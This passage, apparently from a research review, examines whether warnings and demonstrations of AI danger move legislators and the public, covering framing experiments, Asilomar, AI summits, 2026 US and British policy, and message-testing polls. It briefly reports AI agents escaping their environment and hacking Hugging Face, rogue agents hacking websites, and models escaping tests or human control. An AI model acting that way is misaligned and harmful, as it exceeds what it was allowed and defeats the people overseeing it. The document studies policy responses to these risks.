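In a field experiment on AI policy published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested campaigners' usual assumption that politicians respond to vivid stories. Working with a think tank, The Future Society, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a message built around a story, one built around expert information, or a plainer message for comparison. They then recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for a webinar on AI policy.

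Stories and expert information attracted about the same amount of interest, measured by clicks, and both attracted more than the plainer message, although one might have expected expertise to do better on such a technical subject. The experiment is good evidence about what gets onto officials' agendas but little evidence about how they vote, since a click takes a few seconds and may have come from an aide. It also didn't directly compare alarm with reassurance, because both stories and expert information can be either alarming or reassuring.

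Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested narrative messages on state legislators and found that the messages could undermine support for early childcare policies. A story can lead listeners to decide who is to blame, and a legislator may blame someone the campaigner did not have in mind.

Giving legislators facts about a particular bill seems to be a safer choice. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), legislators in one state received research on some pending proposals, chosen at random, and not on others. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he ran the experiment in a southern state. It covered 16 bills and about 75 legislators, and the research affected which bills they supported. Supporting a bill is a much bigger step toward a law than a click is. The result also resembles the finding from fear-appeal experiments that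 information about the remedy adds more than information about the threat, although Zelizer did not test warnings.

Politicians also respond to how a choice is worded. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and officials must choose between two programmes. One will certainly save 200 people. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. When the same programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, most people choose the second.

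Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave a version of this puzzle to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to the study's *Supporting Materials*, 41% chose the gamble when the options were described as lives saved, and 80% when they were described as deaths. Among ordinary citizens the figures were 36% and 71%. Experience in office evidently doesn't protect politicians from the effect. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found the same effect among 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding these politicians that voters would judge them made them more willing to gamble, but only if they wanted to be re-elected. A similar reminder made no clear difference to the members of parliament.

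These results suggest that talk of losses doesn't reliably make officials cautious about AI. A minister who hears that regulation will certainly end the country's lead over China may prefer to gamble on leaving AI unregulated rather than accept a sure loss. If an adviser describes the same regulation as a way to keep the benefits the country already has, the minister may prefer regulation as the safe choice. Nobody has tested this with real decisions about AI, where the odds are unknown and people disagree about which option is the gamble.

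The parliamentary study also found that politicians preferred whichever policy they were told was already in place more strongly than citizens did. They were more willing to continue a failing programme, too. When asked whether to put another $100 million into a business loan scheme that had returned less than promised, 84% of the politicians agreed, compared with 71% of citizens. Most countries have few rules for frontier AI, so a warning has to overcome this preference for existing policy before it can change anything. The same preference should help to protect a rule once it exists.

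### The Asilomar pause

Scientists have occasionally paused their own research because they feared it was dangerous. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, so they asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger of each experiment.

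The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Researchers who took its money, including most American scientists in the field, had to follow them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977, but Congress passed none. As experiments continued without an accident, the institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval.

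So alarm did produce a pause and then a rule within two years of the letter. The scientists also had a remedy they believed in, which was to work in sealed rooms with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. The pause lasted about seven months, hardly anyone had money at stake yet, and a single agency could enforce the rules by withholding grants. In 2026, by contrast, AI developers had only incomplete remedies, their investors had committed enormous sums, and no funding agency could cut them off.

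The later loosening of the Asilomar rules is harder to judge. It is sensible to relax a rule because experiments have shown the danger to be small, but NASA's managers thought they were doing the same when damaged seals kept surviving launches. The Asilomar approach was better because the precautions came first and the evidence of safety accumulated while they were in force. Still, a run of safe years can't show whether the original fear was justified.

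### From Bletchley to Paris

Few officials had thought much about AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases among both Republicans (43% to 68%) and Democrats (75% to 84%). The share who expected AI to be bad overall by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

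The survey cannot show whether ChatGPT or the warnings about it changed these officials' minds. By the second survey, in May and June 2023, they could have used the chatbot and read both the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

Legislators proposed many AI laws but passed few of them. Hatz and colleagues report that members of Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191 bills and enacted 14, or about 7%. Most of the state laws dealt with narrow subjects such as fake political advertisements or the government's own use of AI.

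Governments' alarm peaked that November, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain set up an institute to test frontier models, but developers gave it access voluntarily. Less than three weeks later, France, Germany and Italy, which had all signed the declaration, proposed that the EU let developers of the most general AI models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

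President Biden had gone further a few days before the summit with an executive order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The order was binding, but a later president could revoke it alone, and President Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025.

The tone had reversed by the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week, and the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

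But binding rules increased during this optimistic year. The EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, began to apply in stages. Its bans on a few uses of AI took effect a week before the Paris summit. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, including a duty to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models. In September California passed the law on frontier AI that lets the state fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. New York followed in December. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported both laws and a similar one that Illinois passed in early 2026.

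These laws started in a more worried period. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Prominent scientists urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it. The 2025 law, which he signed, was a narrower second attempt. Because a law can take years to pass, it is misleading to compare the tone of debate in a given year with the laws passed that year. Alarm in 2023 may have helped produce rules that arrived while the leaders of several governments were talking about opportunity.

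The optimistic tone may also have had a delayed effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, by up to 16 months from August 2026. It gave practical reasons, including that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but businesses and the US government were also pressing it to loosen the rules. The proposal left in place the duties that already applied to general-purpose models, which are the duties most relevant to warnings of catastrophe.

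### After Claude Mythos

In April 2026, the security flaws that Claude Mythos had found gave officials a more specific reason to worry than a forecast. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that in earlier years it had been hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. He thought that Mythos had now put the risks beyond doubt and that many policymakers had become more open to acting, but that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

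The US government then did more about AI in a month than it had done since Trump took office. In June the president signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched a Mythos-class model for general use, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

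Forcing a company to withdraw a product is about as binding as government action gets, but it isn't a rule that developers can read in advance. According to The Information, in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether officials block the most dangerous models or the ones whose makers they dislike.

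Amodei offered a better-designed remedy. With his essay, Anthropic published a proposal for a law that would treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control or speed up AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. In Kingdon's terms, the company supplied both the problem and the solution. Signé describes research on large technology companies that already play both roles, and the researchers worry that these companies put their own interests first. A developer that can afford outside testing might favor making it compulsory for smaller rivals.

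The sequence suggests that demonstrated capability led this administration to act when years of warnings had not. The kind of danger probably explains part of the difference. Hacking was already a crime and a military concern, with agencies responsible for it, and officials could picture an attack on a bank. Export controls also let them act without asking Congress. If a model had shown an ability that no existing agency handled, the same officials might have been slower. The demonstration also came with alarm, since Anthropic announced Mythos with a warning and held the model back, so everyone knew how seriously to take it.

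### A resignation and a recess

A more direct test of warnings came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was leaving Anthropic because companies were developing AI irresponsibly (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

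Politicians noticed the warnings within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, after a decade of hearings and failed proposals. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after Coxon and other employees spoke out, and found that the warnings had also revived older bills. By mid-September, members of Congress were promoting at least four proposals.

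| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
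| Senators John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Not yet published, but based on an earlier bill about innovation and accountability |

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year before Coxon resigned. Like the EPA's draft before Love Canal, it was ready but needed a political opportunity to pass. When they asked the leaders of Congress for a vote, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents hacking into websites had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. They did not rely on Coxon's warning.

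The September warnings seem to have prompted Congress to act, with the July hack serving as the argument for acting. The burst of activity came in the week after Coxon's posts, not in the seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Even this is uncertain, because Congress is usually in recess in August and September may have been its first chance to respond.

None of the bills reached a vote before the recess. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that no bill had enough support and that neither party had agreed on a plan. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. Several senators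 said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch that day.

People who wanted a law were also divided. The Obernolte-Trahan bill was the most comprehensive, but some Democrats and safety campaigners disliked its override of state laws. Their concern was reasonable, because California, New York and Illinois already required developers to disclose their safety procedures, and a weak federal law could have left developers with fewer binding duties than before. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the responsible Senate committee, opposed overriding the states unless the federal standard was strong.

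In Kingdon's terms, most members of Congress now saw a problem and solutions had been proposed, but the politics was unfavourable. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers broadly more willing to regulate but noted that the process might be slow. The House left for a six-week recess, until after the November elections. By 28 September the Senate was beginning its last week before the elections, and the only AI measure it might plausibly pass was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The next day the White House announced its one-page accord with the developers, which no court can enforce.

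The exception for electricity fits earlier research by Daniel Schiff on social media. Signé reports that Schiff found policymakers' attention to AI followed public discussion of its economic effects, but not of its ethics. An expensive electricity bill is an economic problem that a voter can take to a legislator. The finding is a correlation, though, and it doesn't directly cover warnings about extinction.

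The contrast between June and September is weaker evidence than it looks that officials respond to demonstrations and ignore warnings, because the two months differed in other ways. In June the president could act alone. In September supporters of a law needed majorities in both chambers, 60 votes to get most bills through the Senate, and the signature of a president who opposed them, all within weeks of an election. Another demonstration like Mythos might not have produced a law in those weeks either. Congress had not legislated in response to the July hack, which was also a demonstration.

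Warnings may also work more slowly than demonstrations. Senninger and Seeberg, in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, list four kinds of information that earlier research had linked to politicians' attention: public concern, the attention of rival parties, news stories and statistics. A widely read resignation can generate the first three within a week. Officials who want statistics have to wait for incidents or tests. A law requiring outside testing would provide those statistics.

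### Washington and London in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Until then the bills remain in committee, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports. Any that have not passed when the old Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran are forming the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin has called for a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. A caucus has no formal power, but it can settle on a proposal before the next crisis. A joint committee could do more, because its members and staff would remain after public attention had moved on. Slotkin has also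 called for a pause in AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants both a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

The change of majority helps in the decision window, but Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, doubts that Congress will regulate the industry whatever the public thinks, because technology companies finance campaigns and help to write the rules. If Kingdon's explanation is right and the obstacle was mainly timing and a lack of agreement, the new Congress should pass something in 2027. If Massie's is right and the obstacle was mainly money, the proposals are likely to stall again or pass in a form the companies prefer.

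In Britain, the government's tone on AI has changed more than the law. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on all countries to agree that people must stay in control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

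A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September. Burnham later indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for this, since few frontier developers are based in Britain and a British law alone might only lead them to release their models elsewhere. But an agreement among twenty governments with different interests could take years to negotiate. Britain still has no law specifically for frontier AI, three years after it hosted the Bletchley summit.

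## Which messages win public support for AI rules?

A bill that lacks a majority may gain one if enough voters ask for it, so academics, campaigners and market researchers have tested which messages about AI make people want rules. Warnings raised support for regulation slightly, and a hopeful article about ways to reduce the danger raised it about as much. But polls suggest that most people already favour regulation, so a campaign may gain more by making them care about it than by persuading them to support it.

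### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared fearful and hopeful messages by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles, or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article described only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one described the risks first and then those efforts.

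The fearful article did the most to convince people that AI was dangerous. Roniger asked participants to rate the risk to humanity's existence from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Readers of the fearful article were more likely than people who had read nothing to choose 7 (9% versus 2%) and only a third as likely to choose 1. The mixed article had a smaller effect on perceived risk, and the hopeful article had the smallest.

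Fear also did the most to raise support for a six-month pause on some AI development. People who felt afraid as they read were more likely to support the pause, while those who felt hopeful were less likely to.

Roniger asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles supported the agency more than people who had read nothing. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between two articles only if it was at least 0.23 of a standard deviation. The hopeful article may therefore have raised support somewhat more than the fearful one, or no more at all.

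The hopeful article did about as well as the fearful one partly because readers found it more credible. They also came away more convinced that regulation would work. Fear was still associated with more support for the agency, but Roniger concluded that showing people that regulation can be effective seemed to matter even more than frightening them.

We would expect this pattern from the research on fear appeals, in which information about the remedy often added more than information about the threat. It may also explain why the pause was different. Someone frightened enough can support a pause without believing that officials are competent, but has little reason to support creating an agency they think can't do its job.

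The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the articles worked. Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not people's trust in the articles or their confidence in regulation, and a reader who already liked regulators may have been readier to believe a hopeful article about them. Roniger also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that choosing the statistical analyses had been difficult. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, pointed out that the study used only one article for each tone, so a striking example in one article could account for an apparent effect of emotion.

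Fearful and hopeful articles had similar effects on what readers planned to do next. Both groups were more inclined than the comparison group to look for more information and to start a conversation about AI's risks within six months. The effects were small, and nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

### Good news about the technology

Roniger's hopeful article gave people confidence in the remedy. Articles that praise AI itself might instead make people feel that no remedy is needed.

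In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested messages about AI on just over 3,000 Americans. Some read an article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read an equally long article on how AI would harm these areas, and a comparison group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

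The article about harms lowered readers' expectations of AI by 0.80 points and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. It also made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand every possible problem before releasing more AI applications. The article about benefits raised readers' expectations by 0.40 points but did not lower their support for regulation. One weakness is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article, so it probably kept more impatient people than the other two groups.

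Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. They gave 2,142 Americans good news about AI and the environment (it can save energy in buildings), bad news (it uses as much electricity as some countries), or no news. People then said how likely they were to support stricter environmental rules for AI companies, from −100 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely). Those given no news averaged 42.

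Bad news raised support by 5.4 points, and good news lowered it by 4.2 points. The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but that result was not statistically significant. If good news had no effect, a fall at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. Brodeur and his colleagues had also decided in advance to test for effects in only one direction, which makes significance easier to reach. Testing in both directions would double the probabilities, to about 14% for good news and just over 5% for bad news. So the study gives modest evidence that bad news increases support for rules and weak evidence that good news reduces it.

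Both experiments changed people's beliefs much more than their support for rules. The scales differ in length, but expressing each effect as a percentage of its scale makes them roughly comparable. Bad news shifted beliefs about AI by 13% in the Georgia State experiment and 15% in the other, but it shifted support for regulation by only 3.5% and 2.7%. The effect on support was about a quarter of the effect on beliefs or less, even though people only had to move a marker on a screen to express support.

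Good news had a clearer effect on other opinions. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, it raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points and made people more interested in buying AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines. A company that advertises AI's benefits might therefore win customers and subsidies without much reducing the demand for regulation.

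Some newer experiments measure how much people like AI, not whether they want rules for it. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments, with 862 and 868 people, that compared articles stressing AI's progress with articles stressing its risks. In the first, people who read about progress trusted AI more. In the second, participants used a chatbot after reading, and the progress article affected their opinion of it only indirectly, by making them less afraid. But people can trust a technology and still want it regulated. Passengers trust airliners partly because inspectors check them, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still want its maker to test it.

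*How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement indirectly raised support for AI research, partly by making people more hopeful. Someone who supports AI research might want more regulation, less, or the same amount.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and false information. If they are right, warnings about extinction could raise support for rules meant to prevent it but lower support for rules that address present harms.

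Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

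Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, these headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms.

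People thought present harms were more likely than extinction whichever headlines they saw, although they rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public debate about these risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments answer the objection only for individual readers. One person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a legislative committee may have time for only one hearing before a recess, and a newspaper has only one front page. Years of headlines about extinction could crowd other subjects out of hearings and front pages without changing how much any reader cares about those subjects. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article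 is mostly about what people believed about the risks.

### Which dangers do people respond to?

Campaigners also have to choose which danger to describe. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI's risks, worked on this question with the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction.

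Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas many would call every message "very important" if they rated them one at a time. Messages about jobs came first on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most age groups and other sections of the public, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

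The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and have trouble relating to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They did not test these explanations. The ranking would also make sense if most people simply think they are more likely to lose a job to AI than to die because of it.

A message that comes last in such a ranking may still increase support for regulation. Everyone in this test read a message, and nobody gave an opinion on regulation both before and after, so the test only shows how the messages compare with each other. The result is compatible with Roniger's finding that a frightening article about catastrophe raised support for a pause, but it suggests that an article about jobs might have raised it more.

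It is also unclear which rules people would want after reading about jobs. A worker who fears that AI will replace her may ask for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop an AI agent from escaping a test. Trippenbach's team argues that concern about everyday harms makes AI a bigger political issue, which creates demand for measures against the larger risks. This is plausible, but people in the team's own focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs and still rarely connected the threat with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

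Wording mattered as well as theme. One mental-health message, told as a brief story about a good AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the average for its theme. Without it, people picked mental-health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsily worded message can change how the themes rank.

People who choose to hear about extinction from AI respond quite differently from the general public. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70% afterwards. But people who attend such a talk are unusual, and the study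 had no comparison group, so campaigners should not expect the same response from a random voter.

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems, advises against dwelling on extinction. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three survey experiments with 7,867 Americans, along with interviews and discussion groups. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, explaining that people are involved at every stage, and giving concrete examples of how biased data hurts particular communities.

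The institute published this advice in 2026 but ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, so the earliest participants had never seen ChatGPT. The experiments tested messages about bias, and none tested alarm against hope. The institute also asked participants about policies, but it bases its recommendations on changes in what they understood. For example, people who read that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful scored 6.5% higher than the comparison group on recognising that biased AI can cause harm.

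The usefulness of the FrameWorks Institute's advice also depends on which danger a campaigner wants to prevent. In discussion groups, people who had feared an AI takeover seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious. The institute considers this progress because it frees people to think about bias and what they can control. But a campaigner who wants developers to guard against losing control of AI would see it as a setback, since software can break out of a test environment whether or not it is conscious.

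In the summer of 2026, the opinion-research firm Engagious found that describing an AI incident made catastrophic risks more believable than citing tech executives' warnings did. It played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reaction from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the late July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

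The change is striking, but focus groups can't show how large the effect would be among the public. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and each round had different participants. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping an argument that AI makes people dumber, adding one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes might have helped.

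If the Hugging Face story did make the difference, who delivers a warning may matter less than whether it describes something that has happened. Brodeur and colleagues found that attributing the same message to a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference to people's opinions. Technology executives may be an exception, because they profit from the product they warn about.

Participants also supported the six policies Engagious proposed, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. A script that promised great benefits from AI did badly with both sides because people did not believe its claims about longer lives, more food or endlessly patient tutors.

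The table compares the experiments and the message test. In the experiments, but not the message test, researchers randomly assigned the messages each person saw and compared the groups' answers.

| Who ran it | People | Messages | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | 1,200 in the US | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article, or none | Perceived risk; support for a regulator and a pause | Fear raised perceived risk and support for a pause most; all three articles raised support for a regulator |
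| Georgia State University | About 3,000 in the US | Article on AI's harms or benefits, or a definition only | Importance of federal regulation (seven-point scale) | Harms +0.21; benefits no significant change |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 in the US | Good, bad or no news about AI and the environment | Support for environmental rules (−100 to 100) | Bad news +5.4; good news −4.2, not significant |
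| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and UK | Headlines on extinction, present harms or benefits, or none | Beliefs about AI's risks | Extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe and did not consistently lower concern about present harms |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | 862 and 868 in Germany | Article on progress or on risk | Trust in AI | Progress raised trust directly in the first experiment only |
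| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 in the US | Explanations of AI and bias, or none | Understanding of AI and bias | Several explanations improved understanding |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | 18 messages on six themes | Which message was most and least compelling | Jobs first, children second, extinction last |

### What people wanted already

Messages can't raise support for regulation very far if most people already favour it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and found that 65%, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative one.

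Campaign groups report even larger majorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. The poll's margin of error of 2.2 percentage points covers only chance variation in who answered, not the effect of question wording.

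The wording of a poll question can affect the result much more than chance does. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which each question forced a choice between two approaches. Only 17% chose no regulation when the alternative was an outright ban, but only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI when a different alternative was offered. A campaigner could quote the first result as support for drastic action and the second as opposition to it. The institute also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but few people would object to an off switch before hearing about its possible drawbacks.

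An academic experiment better shows what people prefer when they have to make trade-offs. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

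People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That was about four times the gap between governments and companies or between international and national rules. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, where national policy has emphasised innovation. In China it was too weak to be statistically significant. Even the less popular options scored above the middle of the rating scale, so people wanted regulation whatever its design.

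In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ on this. Lundgren and Tallberg did not randomly assign how worried people were, so the survey can't show on its own that worry causes the preference, but the result is consistent with the small effects of warnings in the experiments. People with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Legislators and executives mostly belong to that group, so they may misjudge how much caution the public wants.

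### Did the warnings of 2026 change opinion?

Polls can show whether opinion has moved only if they ask similar people the same question. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI's growth. The six-point difference does not show that concern rose over the year, because likely voters are older and follow the news more closely than other adults, and the questions were not identical.

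Pew's own polls are a better guide, because it has repeated its question for years. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. As with the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, either ChatGPT or the warnings about AI could explain the jump. But concern then stayed level for two years while the warnings continued. Either the later warnings had little effect on this measure, or something else, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, offset their effect.

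It is similarly hard to tell whether Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 raised public concern about AI. Concern was already high in the spring, so a poll that found great concern in October would not show that the resignation caused it. The pollster would need to have asked the same question before the resignation.

Annenberg's surveys provide such a baseline. The Annenberg Public Policy Center put its main questions about AI to a second sample, of 1,320 people, between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That survey ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Repeating the questions in the autumn would therefore measure the combined effect of the hack, the employees' statement on pacing AI, Coxon's resignation and everything else in the news. To isolate the effect of the resignation, a pollster would also have needed to ask the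 questions in late August.

People who follow AI may overestimate how many others hear about even a very public event. Three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, most of Engagious's participants had not heard of it. A campaigner who assumes that voters know about such an incident may leave out the most persuasive part of the story.

### From an answer to a vote

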